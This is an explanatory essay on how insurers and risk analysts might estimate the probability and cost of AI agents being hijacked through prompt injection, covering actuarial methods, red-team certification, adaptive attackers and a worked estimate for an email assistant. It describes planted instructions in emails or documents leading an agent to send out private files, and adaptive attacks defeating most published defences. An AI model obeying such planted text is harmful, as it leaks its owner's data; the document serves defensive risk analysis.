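Insurers usually start with a frequency-severity model, which multiplies the expected number of events per year by the expected loss per event. The earlier figure of $100 a year for the email assistant was calculated this way. Actuaries, the statisticians who do this work, call the result the pure premium, and the insurer adds its expenses, profit and the cost of holding reserves. Actuaries estimate frequency and severity separately because different things affect them. Reading more mail from strangers makes hijacks more frequent, while giving the assistant access to payments makes each one more expensive.

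The model works well for large numbers of unrelated customers, provided the insurer starts with an estimate of how often hijacks happen. An insurer with 1,000 such assistants would expect 20 hijacks a year and see more than 30 in only about one year in 75.

### How many claims are enough?

Credibility theory tells an insurer how far to trust its own claims record. Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, derives the classical standard, under which a record deserves full trust if it has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true rate. If claims arrive independently and the expected number is n, the actual number typically varies by about √n. It falls within 1.645 × √n of the expected number 90% of the time, so the standard requires:

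**1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, which gives n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims**

An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims gives its own record a weight of √(claims / 1,082) and the remaining weight to an earlier or broader estimate.

| Claims on record | Weight given to the record | Margin of error (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | ±52% |
| 100 | 30% | ±16% |
| 270 | 50% | ±10% |
| 1,082 | 100% | ±5% |

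Under a common actuarial standard, an insurer needs 1,082 claims before it can estimate a risk from its own claims data alone. An insurer that covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of a hijack per year, would need almost eleven years to collect that many. By then its customers would have replaced their models many times, and the oldest claims would involve agents that nobody uses. An insurer with fewer claims combines its data with another estimate, which gets 90% of the weight when there are only ten claims. Atkinson warns that this method treats the other estimate as fully reliable, even if it comes from customers unlike the ones being insured. A car insurer can use industry-wide accident rates for that estimate, but for hijacked agents it is mostly judgement.

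*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* sets out a later method, which gives n years of a customer's record a weight of n / (n + K). K is the random variation in one customer's yearly results divided by the variation in true risk between customers. Suppose an insurer believes that assistants average 0.02 hijacks a year and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.02. K is then 50, so one year of experience gets a weight of about 2%. A year without a hijack lowers an assistant's estimate from 0.02 to 0.0196, while a single hijack raises it to 0.039. The insurer therefore learns almost nothing from quiet years about which customers are safe. To calculate K, the insurer also has to know how much the true rates differ, which is as hard to find out as the average.

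The 1,082 claims are enough only for estimating frequency. To estimate the pure premium equally well, an insurer needs 1 + (s / m)² times as many claims, where m is the average claim and s is the standard deviation of claim sizes. If s is three times m, it needs 10,820 claims.

### Ranges in place of records

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), created by Jack Jones, uses expert judgement where insurers lack claims data. The analyst splits the frequency of losses into how often attackers act against a system and how often they succeed, and splits the size of a loss into categories such as response costs, lost productivity and fines. Experts give a range for each quantity, and a Monte Carlo simulation turns the ranges into a distribution of possible financial losses. The FAIR Institute's *Watch Out for these 5 ‘Cyber Risk Quantification’ Methods* argues that scores without a financial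 value are little better than red, yellow and green ratings.

Suppose experts estimate that the email assistant reads two poisoned emails a year, that 1% of them succeed and that a hijack costs $5,000. They are 90% sure that each figure is within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors are unrelated and follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the middle estimate of the yearly loss is $100, with a 90% range from about $2 to $5,400. But the average is about $1,900, because a small chance of very large losses raises it, so an insurer that charged $100 a year would expect to lose money.

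If the experts gave the same best guesses but were sure of them to within a factor of three, the average would be only about $195. The premium can therefore change tenfold depending on how uncertain the experts say they are. Experts often misjudge their own uncertainty, as some in the SaferAI study seem to have done. FAIR makes the assumptions visible and shows which range matters most, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence.

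### What happened with ordinary cyber losses

Insurers have covered conventional cyberattacks for decades, and their experience suggests how well these models might work for agents. Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk*, searched a commercial database of 22,075 business losses from 1971 to 2009 and found 994 cyber incidents. That is fewer than the classical standard requires, even before separating stolen laptops from computer viruses. In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019), they modelled everyday losses separately from extreme ones, because a curve that fits the many small losses can badly underestimate the rare large ones.

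A few claims can decide whether a year is profitable. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, describe a survey of French cyber policies sold through brokers, in which insurers' payouts came to 167% of premiums. Four of the 182 claims accounted for about half of the payouts, and without them the figure would have been 85%.

Losses like these have a heavy tail, which means that very large ones are not as rare as a bell curve would suggest. Lopez and colleagues describe the tail with this formula:

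**chance that a loss exceeds y ≈ C / y^(1/γ)**

C is roughly constant for large losses, and a higher γ means a heavier tail. If γ is 2, losses ten times as large are still about a third as common, so each tenfold increase in size adds more to the average than the one before. For any γ above 1, the average is infinite in the model, so no pure premium exists. For γ between 0.5 and 1, the average exists but the variance is infinite, so the formula for the number of claims needed gives no finite answer.

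Real losses are finite, and an insurer can cap what it pays. Lopez and colleagues point out that the insurer still has to know the tail of the loss distribution to estimate how often losses will reach the cap, and that a low cap discourages buyers. Some large French companies preferred to spend the money on security instead of insurance.

Researchers disagree about how unusual cyber losses are. In their review *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, Woods and Böhme (2021) concluded that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses are exceptional. That may be compatible with heavy tails, since fires and lawsuits can also produce a few enormous losses. They also found conflicting evidence on whether data breaches are becoming more frequent. Poor data probably explains some of the disagreement. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German organisations* criticises several earlier studies, including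 Eling and Wirfs's, for relying on public loss databases that nobody can show to be complete or representative. Small firms and small losses are especially likely to be missing.

Woods and Böhme also warn that, in simple analyses, firms that spend more on security can appear to suffer more break-ins, because the firms that attackers target most also have the most reason to spend. An insurer could misjudge injection detectors for agents in the same way if banks bought the best ones and also received the most poisoned emails.

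Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, are more optimistic about insurers' ability to tell good risks from bad. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the quarter that paid out the smallest share of their premiums averaged 29% over several years, well below the market average. Trout and colleagues attribute part of the gap to insurers choosing customers carefully and helping them with security. But they grouped the insurers by payout share, the result they wanted to explain, so luck alone would produce some gap, and a few huge claims could make it large.

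### A hundred claims a year, or ten thousand at once

Frequency-severity models assume that customers rarely suffer losses together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of a hijack per year, and pays $50,000 per hijack. The hijacks could be independent, or all the agents could run on one model that a general attack defeats in one year out of a hundred.

| | Independent hijacks | One attack on a shared model |
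|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 100 | 100 |
| Average payout per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| A typical year | 80 to 120 claims | No claims |
| The worst year in a hundred | About $6.2 million | $500 million |

The pure premium is $500 per agent in both cases. If hijacks are independent, an insurer could see within a year or two whether 1% was about right. With a shared model, the insurer has a 90% chance of receiving no claims in ten years, which would look like proof that the agents are safe.

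The shared risk also costs more to insure. If investors want 5% a year for keeping $500 million available, the insurer has to collect $25 million on top of the $5 million in average claims. That raises the premium from $500 to $3,000 per agent, although each agent's chance of a hijack hasn't changed. Adding customers who use the same model increases the largest possible payout instead of spreading the risk.

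Actual risk lies somewhere between these cases. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. Customers of one developer may use different models, and their agents have different tools and filters, so a single attack is unlikely to work on all of them. But attacks often transfer between models, so insuring customers of several developers doesn't remove the risk that one attack will affect many of them.

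Trout and colleagues add that developers patch quickly. They also say that researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread from agent to agent, but that no such attack has caused a major loss. Many firms, they mention, keep a second developer's model as a backup. A backup protects against an outage but wouldn't help much against a hijack that nobody notices.

Conventional attacks have already hit many firms at once. Lopez and colleagues cite the WannaCry attack, which struck about 300,000 computers in 150 countries within a week in 2017 and caused an estimated $2 billion in damage. The effect on insurers was moderate. They also note that an insurer can more easily work out the consequences of a large cloud provider failing if it records which provider each customer uses. An insurer could likewise record which AI models its customers use and add up the cover it has sold to users of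 each one. That total would show the most the insurer could lose through a single model, but not how likely that loss is.

### What insurers excluded and what they sold

Most existing policies were written without AI agents in mind. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from policies that don't mention AI and include no charge for it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and would benefit if insurers priced the risk separately.

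Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content, which includes both simple chatbots and agents that move money. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies evidence for pricing AI risks, says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

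Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep covering the risk. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most were clarifying their policy wording instead of adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policies still cover AI-related events that lead to conventional cyber incidents. Some executives were discussing exclusions for cases where one model's failure harms many customers, as in the right-hand column of the table.

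A hijack involves an outside attacker, so it fits a cyber policy better than an agent's unprompted mistake does. But the hijacked agent uses access that its owner gave it, so a policy that requires unauthorised access might not pay. An exclusion for faults in the underlying model could also cause a dispute. A hijack succeeds because the model followed the planted text and had the necessary tools from its owner, so each side could blame a different cause. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding model failures for now, but admit that insurers often can't identify the cause of a loss without detailed logs.

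If one message hijacks 50 of a firm's agents, that may count as one event or as 50, depending on the policy's wording. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two.

Munich Re, AXA XL and Armilla now sell policies specifically for AI, covering problems such as poor performance and false output. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50 million for separate AI policies, and smaller limits for AI cover added to existing policies. They describe the products as expensive but quote no prices. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk.

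### Red-team tests as a substitute for claims

AIUC, which launched publicly in July 2025, ties its insurance to tests. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for an agent's security, safety and reliability. To be certified, an agent must reach set scores in tests that are repeated every quarter. Fortune (2025) reported that the price of cover would reflect how safe the system was. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy based on the standard. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, including prompt injections.

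Trout and colleagues call test scores "quasi-actuarial data", meaning that insurers can use them in place of claims data until they have enough claims. Tests describe the current agent rather than last year's, as claims do, and tests can also distinguish two agents that run on the same model. The proposed premium is the product of severity, probability and usage, adjusted for the agent's design, its industry and the risk of simultaneous losses, then divided by one minus the profit margin.

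Testing gives more convincing probabilities for errors than for hijacks. To estimate how often a customer-service agent invents a refund policy, a tester can ask it typical customer questions, because any real question could trigger that error. Trout and colleagues therefore estimate probability from tests under expected conditions, and use red-team tests mainly to learn how bad a failure could be. But a hijack needs an attacker, so ordinary questions won't reveal its probability. Even 5,000 simulated attacks can't show how often the agent will encounter real ones.

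Insurers can use test scores to justify a discount without knowing how often an agent will encounter attacks. If attacks succeed half as often on one agent as on a similar agent facing the same attackers, the first agent's expected losses from hijacking should be about half as large. Trout and colleagues propose lower premiums for stronger defences such as CaMeL, and note that cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good security. However, the base price could still be ten times too high or too low.

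AIUC also has a conflict of interest, since it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. An insurer that pays for losses from hijacks has a reason to test honestly, but a weaker one if another company bears most of those losses or if a large loss is unlikely for years.

### Does a premium reveal a probability?

Suppose an insurer charges $300 a year to cover the email assistant, and a hijack costs its owner $5,000. Dividing the premium by the loss gives a 6% chance of a hijack per year, but other assumptions about the same premium give very different estimates.

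| What the $300 pays for | Implied chance of a hijack per year |
|---|---|
| Hijacks only, with no expenses or profit | 6% |
| One third for hijacks, the rest for expenses, reserves and profit | 2% |
| The same, but the insurer pays only half of each loss | 4% |
| One third for claims, of which hijacks are a tenth | 0.2% |

Insurers rarely disclose how they divide a premium in this way. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of firms buying AI cover, assumes a multiplier of 2.95 to account for extreme losses, expenses and reserves, rather than measuring it from the market. Competition also affects prices, since an insurer that wants to enter a new market may charge less than it expects to pay out.

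Even if an insurer publishes its full calculation, the premium only helps estimate the risks that the policy covers. If a policy excludes attacks that hit many customers at once, its price reflects only the risk of isolated hijacks. The agents most vulnerable to those widespread attacks could therefore have the cheapest policy.

Differences between the premiums an insurer charges are more informative than price changes across the market. If an insurer offers two similar firms the same cover but charges one half as much, it probably believes the agent at the firm paying less is safer. A market-wide price rise could mean that hijacks have become more common, but it could also follow one expensive claim or a shortage of capital.

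An insurance premium can be useful even if it doesn't reveal how likely a hijacking is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which concerns the developers of the most advanced AI, argues that a crude premium can make a company take future losses into account. An insurer that can't tell careful companies from careless ones can't reward care, but it can make a risky activity cost more, so companies do less of it. Similarly, a firm might connect fewer mailboxes to an agent if each one raised its premium.

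### New risks that insurers have priced before

Insurers often reply that they have never waited for perfect data. Trout and colleagues' best example is nuclear power, where early insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years and a government report from the period estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

That is an impressive result, although accuracy within a factor of ten is a much looser standard than credibility theory's 5%. The insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants, so they had evidence beyond the number of past accidents. Reactors also changed slowly, so an inspection stayed useful for years. Trout and colleagues see the faster development of agents as an advantage because insurers can learn from each new version sooner, but each new version also makes some of what insurers have learned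 out of date.

Shared records helped in medicine. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims to find out what had gone wrong. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and doctors who adopted the recommended practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Insurers could pool reports of hijacked agents in the same way, though many hijacks may go unreported because they are easier to overlook than a patient's death.

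Insurers can also sell cover without a good estimate if they limit what they can lose. They can cap payouts, exclude failures that hit many customers at once, reset the price every year and pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. About half of all cyber premiums go to reinsurers. These measures let the cyber insurance market grow to nearly $15 billion in 2025 despite the poor data, so a working market for agent insurance wouldn't prove that anyone knows the chance of a hijack.

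Terrorism is a closer precedent for hijacking than the nuclear accidents or the deaths under anaesthesia, which nobody intended. Attackers choose their targets, and one plan can harm many policyholders. After September 11, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly that major construction projects stopped, and the market recovered only after governments stepped in.

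## Does a probability mean anything against an attacker who adapts?

Terrorists look at the defences before they choose a target, which is one reason terrorism is hard to insure. Someone who hijacks AI agents can do the same, so an estimate based on past attacks may become inaccurate once an agent's owner acts on it. Terrorism risk analysts have argued for years about whether this makes probabilities useless, and most of their arguments also apply to AI agents.

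### A game with two channels

Suppose an attack on the email assistant succeeds 1% of the time if it arrives in an email and 10% of the time if it arrives in a shared document. Past attacks were split evenly between the two, so the owner estimates that an attack has a 5.5% chance of success. An attacker who knows that documents work better will use only documents and succeed 10% of the time.

The owner then hardens the document channel until attacks through it work only 0.5% of the time. The same calculation now gives 0.75%, but the attacker switches to email and succeeds 1% of the time. The estimate was too low both before and after the hardening. The hardening was still worthwhile, because it cut this attacker's chance of success by a factor of ten.

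The estimate can also lead the owner to harden the wrong channel. If 90% of past attacks came by email and succeeded 1% of the time, and the rest came through documents and succeeded 10% of the time, the estimate would be 1.9%. Hardening email so that only 0.1% of attacks succeed would lower the estimate to 1.09%, but an attacker who picks the weaker channel would still use documents and succeed 10% of the time.

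### The case against multiplying threat by vulnerability

Several US methods for protecting infrastructure against terrorism used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. The expected loss for the email assistant has almost the same form, with the number of poisoned emails in place of the probability of an attack.

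Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. Suppose an AI assistant resists every attack for half the year and then, after a faulty update, obeys one poisoned email in ten. If attackers notice the change and send all 100 of the year's poisoned emails in the second half, ten succeed. Multiplying 100 emails by the assistant's vulnerability averaged over the year, 5%, gives only five.

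The US National Research Council made a related criticism in 2008, when it reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's computer model of bioterrorism. Experts had assigned probabilities to the terrorists' decisions, as they might to equipment failures. The council concluded that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts can't estimate that probability from past events, because terrorists keep changing their tactics to exploit any weakness they see. The council advised against basing decisions on the model until the department had fixed it. But it said that probability theory was suited to the task, and that decision makers need some sense of how large the probabilities are.

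In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) pointed out that an estimate can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The attacks ranked most likely then never happen. If the attacker instead trusts the experts and chooses whatever they rank first, their top prediction comes true even if they ranked the attacks at random. Developers' published hijacking rates could have either effect, since attackers can read them.

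Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both targets lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's better choice, so a conventional analysis recommends defending only against it. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

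| What the attacker can find out first | Protect against B only | Protect against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can test plan B in advance and finds that it would fail, they will switch to plan A, which the defender has left unprotected. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Here, that defence is to protect both targets. But if the attacker can't learn anything useful, protecting both leads to twice as many expected deaths as protecting only against plan B.

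Their other main example shows how past data can point to the wrong weakness. The figures are invented.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do better with type B, and type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because skilled attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against type A, and if this pushes attackers towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The example includes no reason for skilled attackers to avoid type B, and if they had a good one, they might not switch. Still, contest results could mislead in the same way if the best participants concentrated on one kind of agent.

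### Ezell's defence of the formula

Brown and Cox were replying to a 2010 article by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, who had called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns an earthquake, a machine or a terrorist. In a later letter, Ezell and Collins added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. They also objected that small invented examples don't prove the alternative methods would work at full scale.

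In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They also quoted an evaluation of a US military research project that forecast political crises. A simple model that relied heavily on each country's recent past came close to the target of 80% accuracy, but it would miss every new conflict. A forecast that next year's hijacking rate will match this year's could likewise do well for years and then miss the start of a large campaign.

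Brown and Cox are right that the formula can give bad advice, but Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can hold a reasonable degree of belief about an attacker's choice. Using only what the defender knows, Brown and Cox calculate that if the attacker can find out whether plan B would work, the defender should expect plan B with 60% probability and plan A with 40%. They also accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn. Their examples therefore rule out reusing an estimate unchanged when the defences or the attacker's knowledge change, but not estimating probabilities for adaptive attackers.

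### Doubts from computer security

Computer security researchers had their own reasons to distrust numerical estimates of security. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed attempts to produce them from 1981 to 2008. It found that few of the methods had been compared with data from systems in use, and that many of their assumptions came from other fields without good evidence that they suited security. The problem was still open six years later, when *An Investigation About the Absence of Validation on Security Quantification Methods* (Miani, Zarpelão and Mendes, 2015) returned to it.

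*Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, replied that Verendel set too broad a test by asking whether numbers can correctly represent security. Numbers can't correctly represent a person's health either, but doctors still measure useful aspects of it. The EPSS forecasts of which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit support this reply, because they are useful even though attackers adapt. But they look only 30 days ahead and draw on far more data than anyone has published about hijacks.

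Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, criticised the opposite habit of calling things insecure without giving a probability or a deadline. Someone who warns that a six-character password will be guessed can never be proved wrong, because the guess may still come later. Herley had used such a password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the warning. If nobody can refute such claims, security advice accumulates, and users can't tell which measures matter most.

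The claim that a determined attacker will eventually hijack any agent may be correct, but no number of years without a hijacking could disprove it, and it doesn't help an owner choose between two safeguards. A claim that 2% of similar assistants will be hijacked within a year is more informative because it could turn out to be wrong, though testing it could take a lot of data. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a safeguard helps.

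### Why agents make the problem worse

Adapting attacks has made them much more successful against agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, although the original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptation also raised the attack success rate CAISI measured on a single model from 11% to 81%.

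Agents also change quickly. Developers replace models within months, and an owner can change the risk in an afternoon by connecting a new tool or rewriting the standing instructions. CAISI argues that evaluations must keep changing because attackers tailor their techniques to specific targets and defences. A short-lived probability can still be useful, as a weather forecast is, but only if someone can estimate it before it goes out of date.

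### Specify the attacker

One reply is to state the probability for a particular kind of attacker instead of for attackers in general. A tester might say that a stranger who sends up to ten emails, can't see the assistant's replies and has never practised on a copy of it succeeds 0.1% of the time. If attackers later get better access, that statement is still true of the stranger it describes, but it doesn't apply to them.

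The conditions on an estimate have to be precise. Herley points out that stating conditions can make a security claim testable, but that "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. Limits on the attacker's hours, money, attempts and access are much easier to check. The conditions also have to specify the attack method if the estimate depends on it. SABER's forecasts, for example, apply only to an attacker who keeps using the same method.

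Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time for strangers, 5% for people who have practised on the same model, and 40% for people with a copy of the whole assistant. These rates alone don't give the overall probability that most owners want. To calculate it, owners also need to know how common each kind of attacker is.

| Strangers | Practised on the model | Have a copy of the assistant | Overall chance per attack |
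|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of attacks | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.23% |
| 90% of attacks | 9% | 1% | 0.94% |

The test results are identical in both rows, but the overall chance differs by a factor of four. Skilled attackers are a small minority in both rows, yet they account for most of the risk in the second. A budget also limits an attacker's resources but not their inventiveness, so if testers fail within 100 hours, a more inventive team might still succeed in the same time.

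### Bound every attacker at once

Cryptographers define a game that lists an attacker's powers, then try to prove that no attacker with those powers and a realistic amount of computing can win more than a tiny share of the time. This way, they avoid guessing what attackers will do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar game for AI systems.

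In their game, a developer first trains the system. The rules specify whether the attacker may tamper with the training data, inspect the finished model, try it out or plant text in the material it reads. The attacker then chooses that material and the user's request, and the system produces a result. The attacker wins if the result fails a fixed test. For the email assistant, the test could be that no private document goes to an unapproved address.

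Systems also make mistakes without an attacker, so Villa and colleagues subtract the normal failure rate:

**advantage = chance of an unacceptable result under attack − (1 − p)**

Here p is the guaranteed chance of an acceptable result without an attack. If the assistant leaks a document 0.1% of the time without an attack and 5.1% of the time under attack, the attacker's advantage is 5 percentage points. The system meets the definition for ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than ε. The attacker in this game also writes the user's request, which a hijacker normally can't do, so a bound that held here would be stronger than hijacking requires.

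A very small ε would largely answer the objection about adaptation. If ε were one in a billion for every email, whatever the attacker had learned from earlier ones, 20,000 poisoned emails a year would cause at most one leak every 50,000 years on average. The owner could rely on that bound without knowing who was attacking or how they chose their methods. If ε were 5%, the bound would be 1,000 leaks a year on average, which could be correct and still leave the owner with little idea of how many to expect.

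It is hard to prove that ε is small. Cryptographers usually show that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem they believe is too hard to solve. An attacker doesn't have to solve any obvious problem of this kind to make a language model follow an instruction. Red-team tests can't prove that ε is small either. If testers succeed 20% of the time against an agent that rarely fails without an attacker, they show that ε is at least about 20%, but another attacker might succeed 90% of the time.

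Villa and colleagues prove that if one system proposes a result, a second accepts or rejects it, and each is secure for its own part of the test, then the combination is secure too. This could help designers divide the problem, but someone still has to show that each part is secure. Villa and colleagues suggest that the checking system may have to be about as complex as the one it checks, so proving anything about it could be equally hard.

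The bound also holds only in the game as defined. Herley separates the assumptions cryptographers make in such proofs about what attackers can't do from those about what attackers can do. A successful attack will expose a mistake of the first kind, but no observation will reveal one of the second, so the owner may keep paying for unnecessary protection.

### Work out the attacker's choice

Game-theoretic models calculate the attacker's choice, as the National Research Council recommended. Cox describes two-level models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then uses those predictions to choose a defence. In the two-channel game, this method shows that hardening email is pointless while documents remain the weaker channel.

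Sometimes the best defence is to be unpredictable. Suppose again that attacks succeed 1% of the time by email and 10% of the time by document, and that the owner can pay a reviewer who can check only one channel a day but catches every attack there. If the reviewer always checks documents, the attacker uses email and succeeds 1% of the time. If the reviewer instead picks a channel at random each day, choosing documents with probability 10/11, an email attack succeeds with probability 1% × 10/11 and a document attack with probability 10% × 1/11. Both are about 0.91%, so the attacker gains nothing by switching, even if they know how the reviewer chooses.

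This 0.91% depends on the two success rates, but not on how past attacks were divided between the channels or on what the attacker prefers. If documents actually work 30% of the time, an attacker who uses them succeeds 2.7% of the time. The model also leaves out any channel the owner has overlooked, such as calendar invitations, and treats every successful attack as equally harmful.

More realistic games need more information about the attacker. Someone who wants one particular contract will choose the attack most likely to work on that firm, while someone who wants any victim may prefer the one that is cheapest to send to thousands. Attackers may also be slow to change. Herley argues that adapting usually takes resources, and that probabilistic methods can be very useful if analysts assume realistic limits on what attackers know and have. Proofpoint similarly suspects that criminals see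 little reason to switch to planted instructions while tricking people still works. A model that assumes a perfectly informed attacker may therefore overstate the current risk, though it will become more accurate if attackers learn.

### Measure what an attack costs

Testers can also estimate how much an attacker must spend per successful hijack. If each poisoned email costs one cent and works 1% of the time, a hijack costs $1 on average, so an attacker who earns $100 from each one has a good reason to continue. Making the assistant 50 times harder to hijack raises the cost to $50, which still leaves a profit, but if it is 200 times harder, the cost is $200 and an attacker who cares only about money should stop.

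The cost of an attack helps explain when attackers will change their behaviour, which a success rate alone doesn't. It also lets owners compare safeguards without knowing how many attackers there are. But it doesn't give the chance of a hijack in a year, and attackers who want revenge or state secrets may attack even at a financial loss.

The cost of an attack is also hard to estimate. If a red team finds a working attack in 100 hours, a team of similar skill needs at most about 100 hours, but someone else may know a quicker way. An attacker can also reuse a text that works. Developing it for $20,000 would lose money if the attacker gained $100 from a single victim, but across 1,000 victims it costs only $20 each. The cost per victim therefore depends on how many agents the same text works on, and it can fall suddenly if someone starts selling the text.

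### Forbid the action

The replies above all try to describe or limit what an attacker can make the model do. A designer can instead make some actions impossible in the software, whatever the model does. An assistant that has no tool for sending messages can't email a document to an attacker, however the attacker adapts.

The owner then needs to know whether the design's assumptions hold, not how often the model follows planted instructions. A rule that lets the assistant email only approved addresses works if the software enforces it on every message, nobody untrusted can edit the list, and the document can't leave by another route, such as a link or a calendar invitation. Engineers can check these conditions and usually fix any mistakes they find, but they can't check how a model would respond to every possible sentence.

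A system that restricts an agent's permissions is weaker if a language model can change the rules. Villa and colleagues examine several such systems, including Progent, which can update its rules in response to the user's requests. They warn that users could lead it to make the rules too permissive, and suggest having a separate checker approve each change. If that checker is also a language model, the owner again has to ask how often an attacker could fool it.

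By Herley's argument, no amount of testing can prove that a design covers every harmful outcome, but one successful attack can show that it doesn't. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through such counterexamples, as scientific theories do. If an attacker uses a calendar invitation to send out a document, the designer has to block that route or narrow the security claim.

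A probability can still describe the remaining doubt. An owner might believe there is a 2% chance that the approved-address rule has a serious flaw. That belief is about the software, so it doesn't rise just because an attacker tries more wordings. But forbidding an action also removes its legitimate uses, so owners who need an assistant to write to strangers must accept some risk that depends on the model's behaviour.

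## How would an estimate be built and checked for calibration?

An owner who accepts some risk of hijacking can estimate that risk by giving each factor in the yearly formula a range and combining the ranges, much as Murray and colleagues did in their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. All the inputs in the estimate below are invented.

### A question that events can answer

The owner first has to define the event being estimated. Suppose the owner wants to estimate the probability that, during 2027, a stranger's email makes the firm's email assistant do something that harms the firm. The assistant runs one named version of a model, with fixed instructions, tools and filters. It summarises and files the mail in one office inbox, reads 20,000 emails a year and can send messages. The attacker sends the same poisoned email to many addresses and never sees a reply. Harm means private information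 leaves the firm or the clean-up costs more than $1,000.

The owner also has to decide how to detect a hijack, for example through a weekly review of the assistant's tool calls. Without such a check, an unnoticed hijack would be scored as if no hijack had happened. The estimate stops applying once the vendor replaces the model.

### From three ranges to one

The low and high values in the table mark a 90% range, so the owner thinks there is a one in ten chance that the true value lies outside it.

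| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of emails carrying an attack | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of successes that cause harm | 15% | 30% | 60% |

The first range is the widest because nobody has published a figure for email. The rate on public web pages, about 0.8 per 100,000, falls inside the range, but it does not cover email and mostly counts pranks.

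A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each input from a lognormal curve fitted to its range, then multiplies the three values by 20,000. One draw might be 1 in 10,000, 0.5% and 40%, which gives 0.004 harmful hijacks a year. After many thousands of draws, the median is 0.0019 a year, or about one every 530 years. The 90% range runs from 0.00003 to 0.13 a year, or one every 35,000 years to one every eight years.

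With lognormal curves, the owner can check the program by hand. The high values are 31.6, 10 and 2 times the middle ones, and these factors combine as follows:

**ln F = √((ln 31.6)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 2)²) = 4.21, so F ≈ 67**

Dividing and multiplying 0.0019 by 67 gives the two ends of the range.

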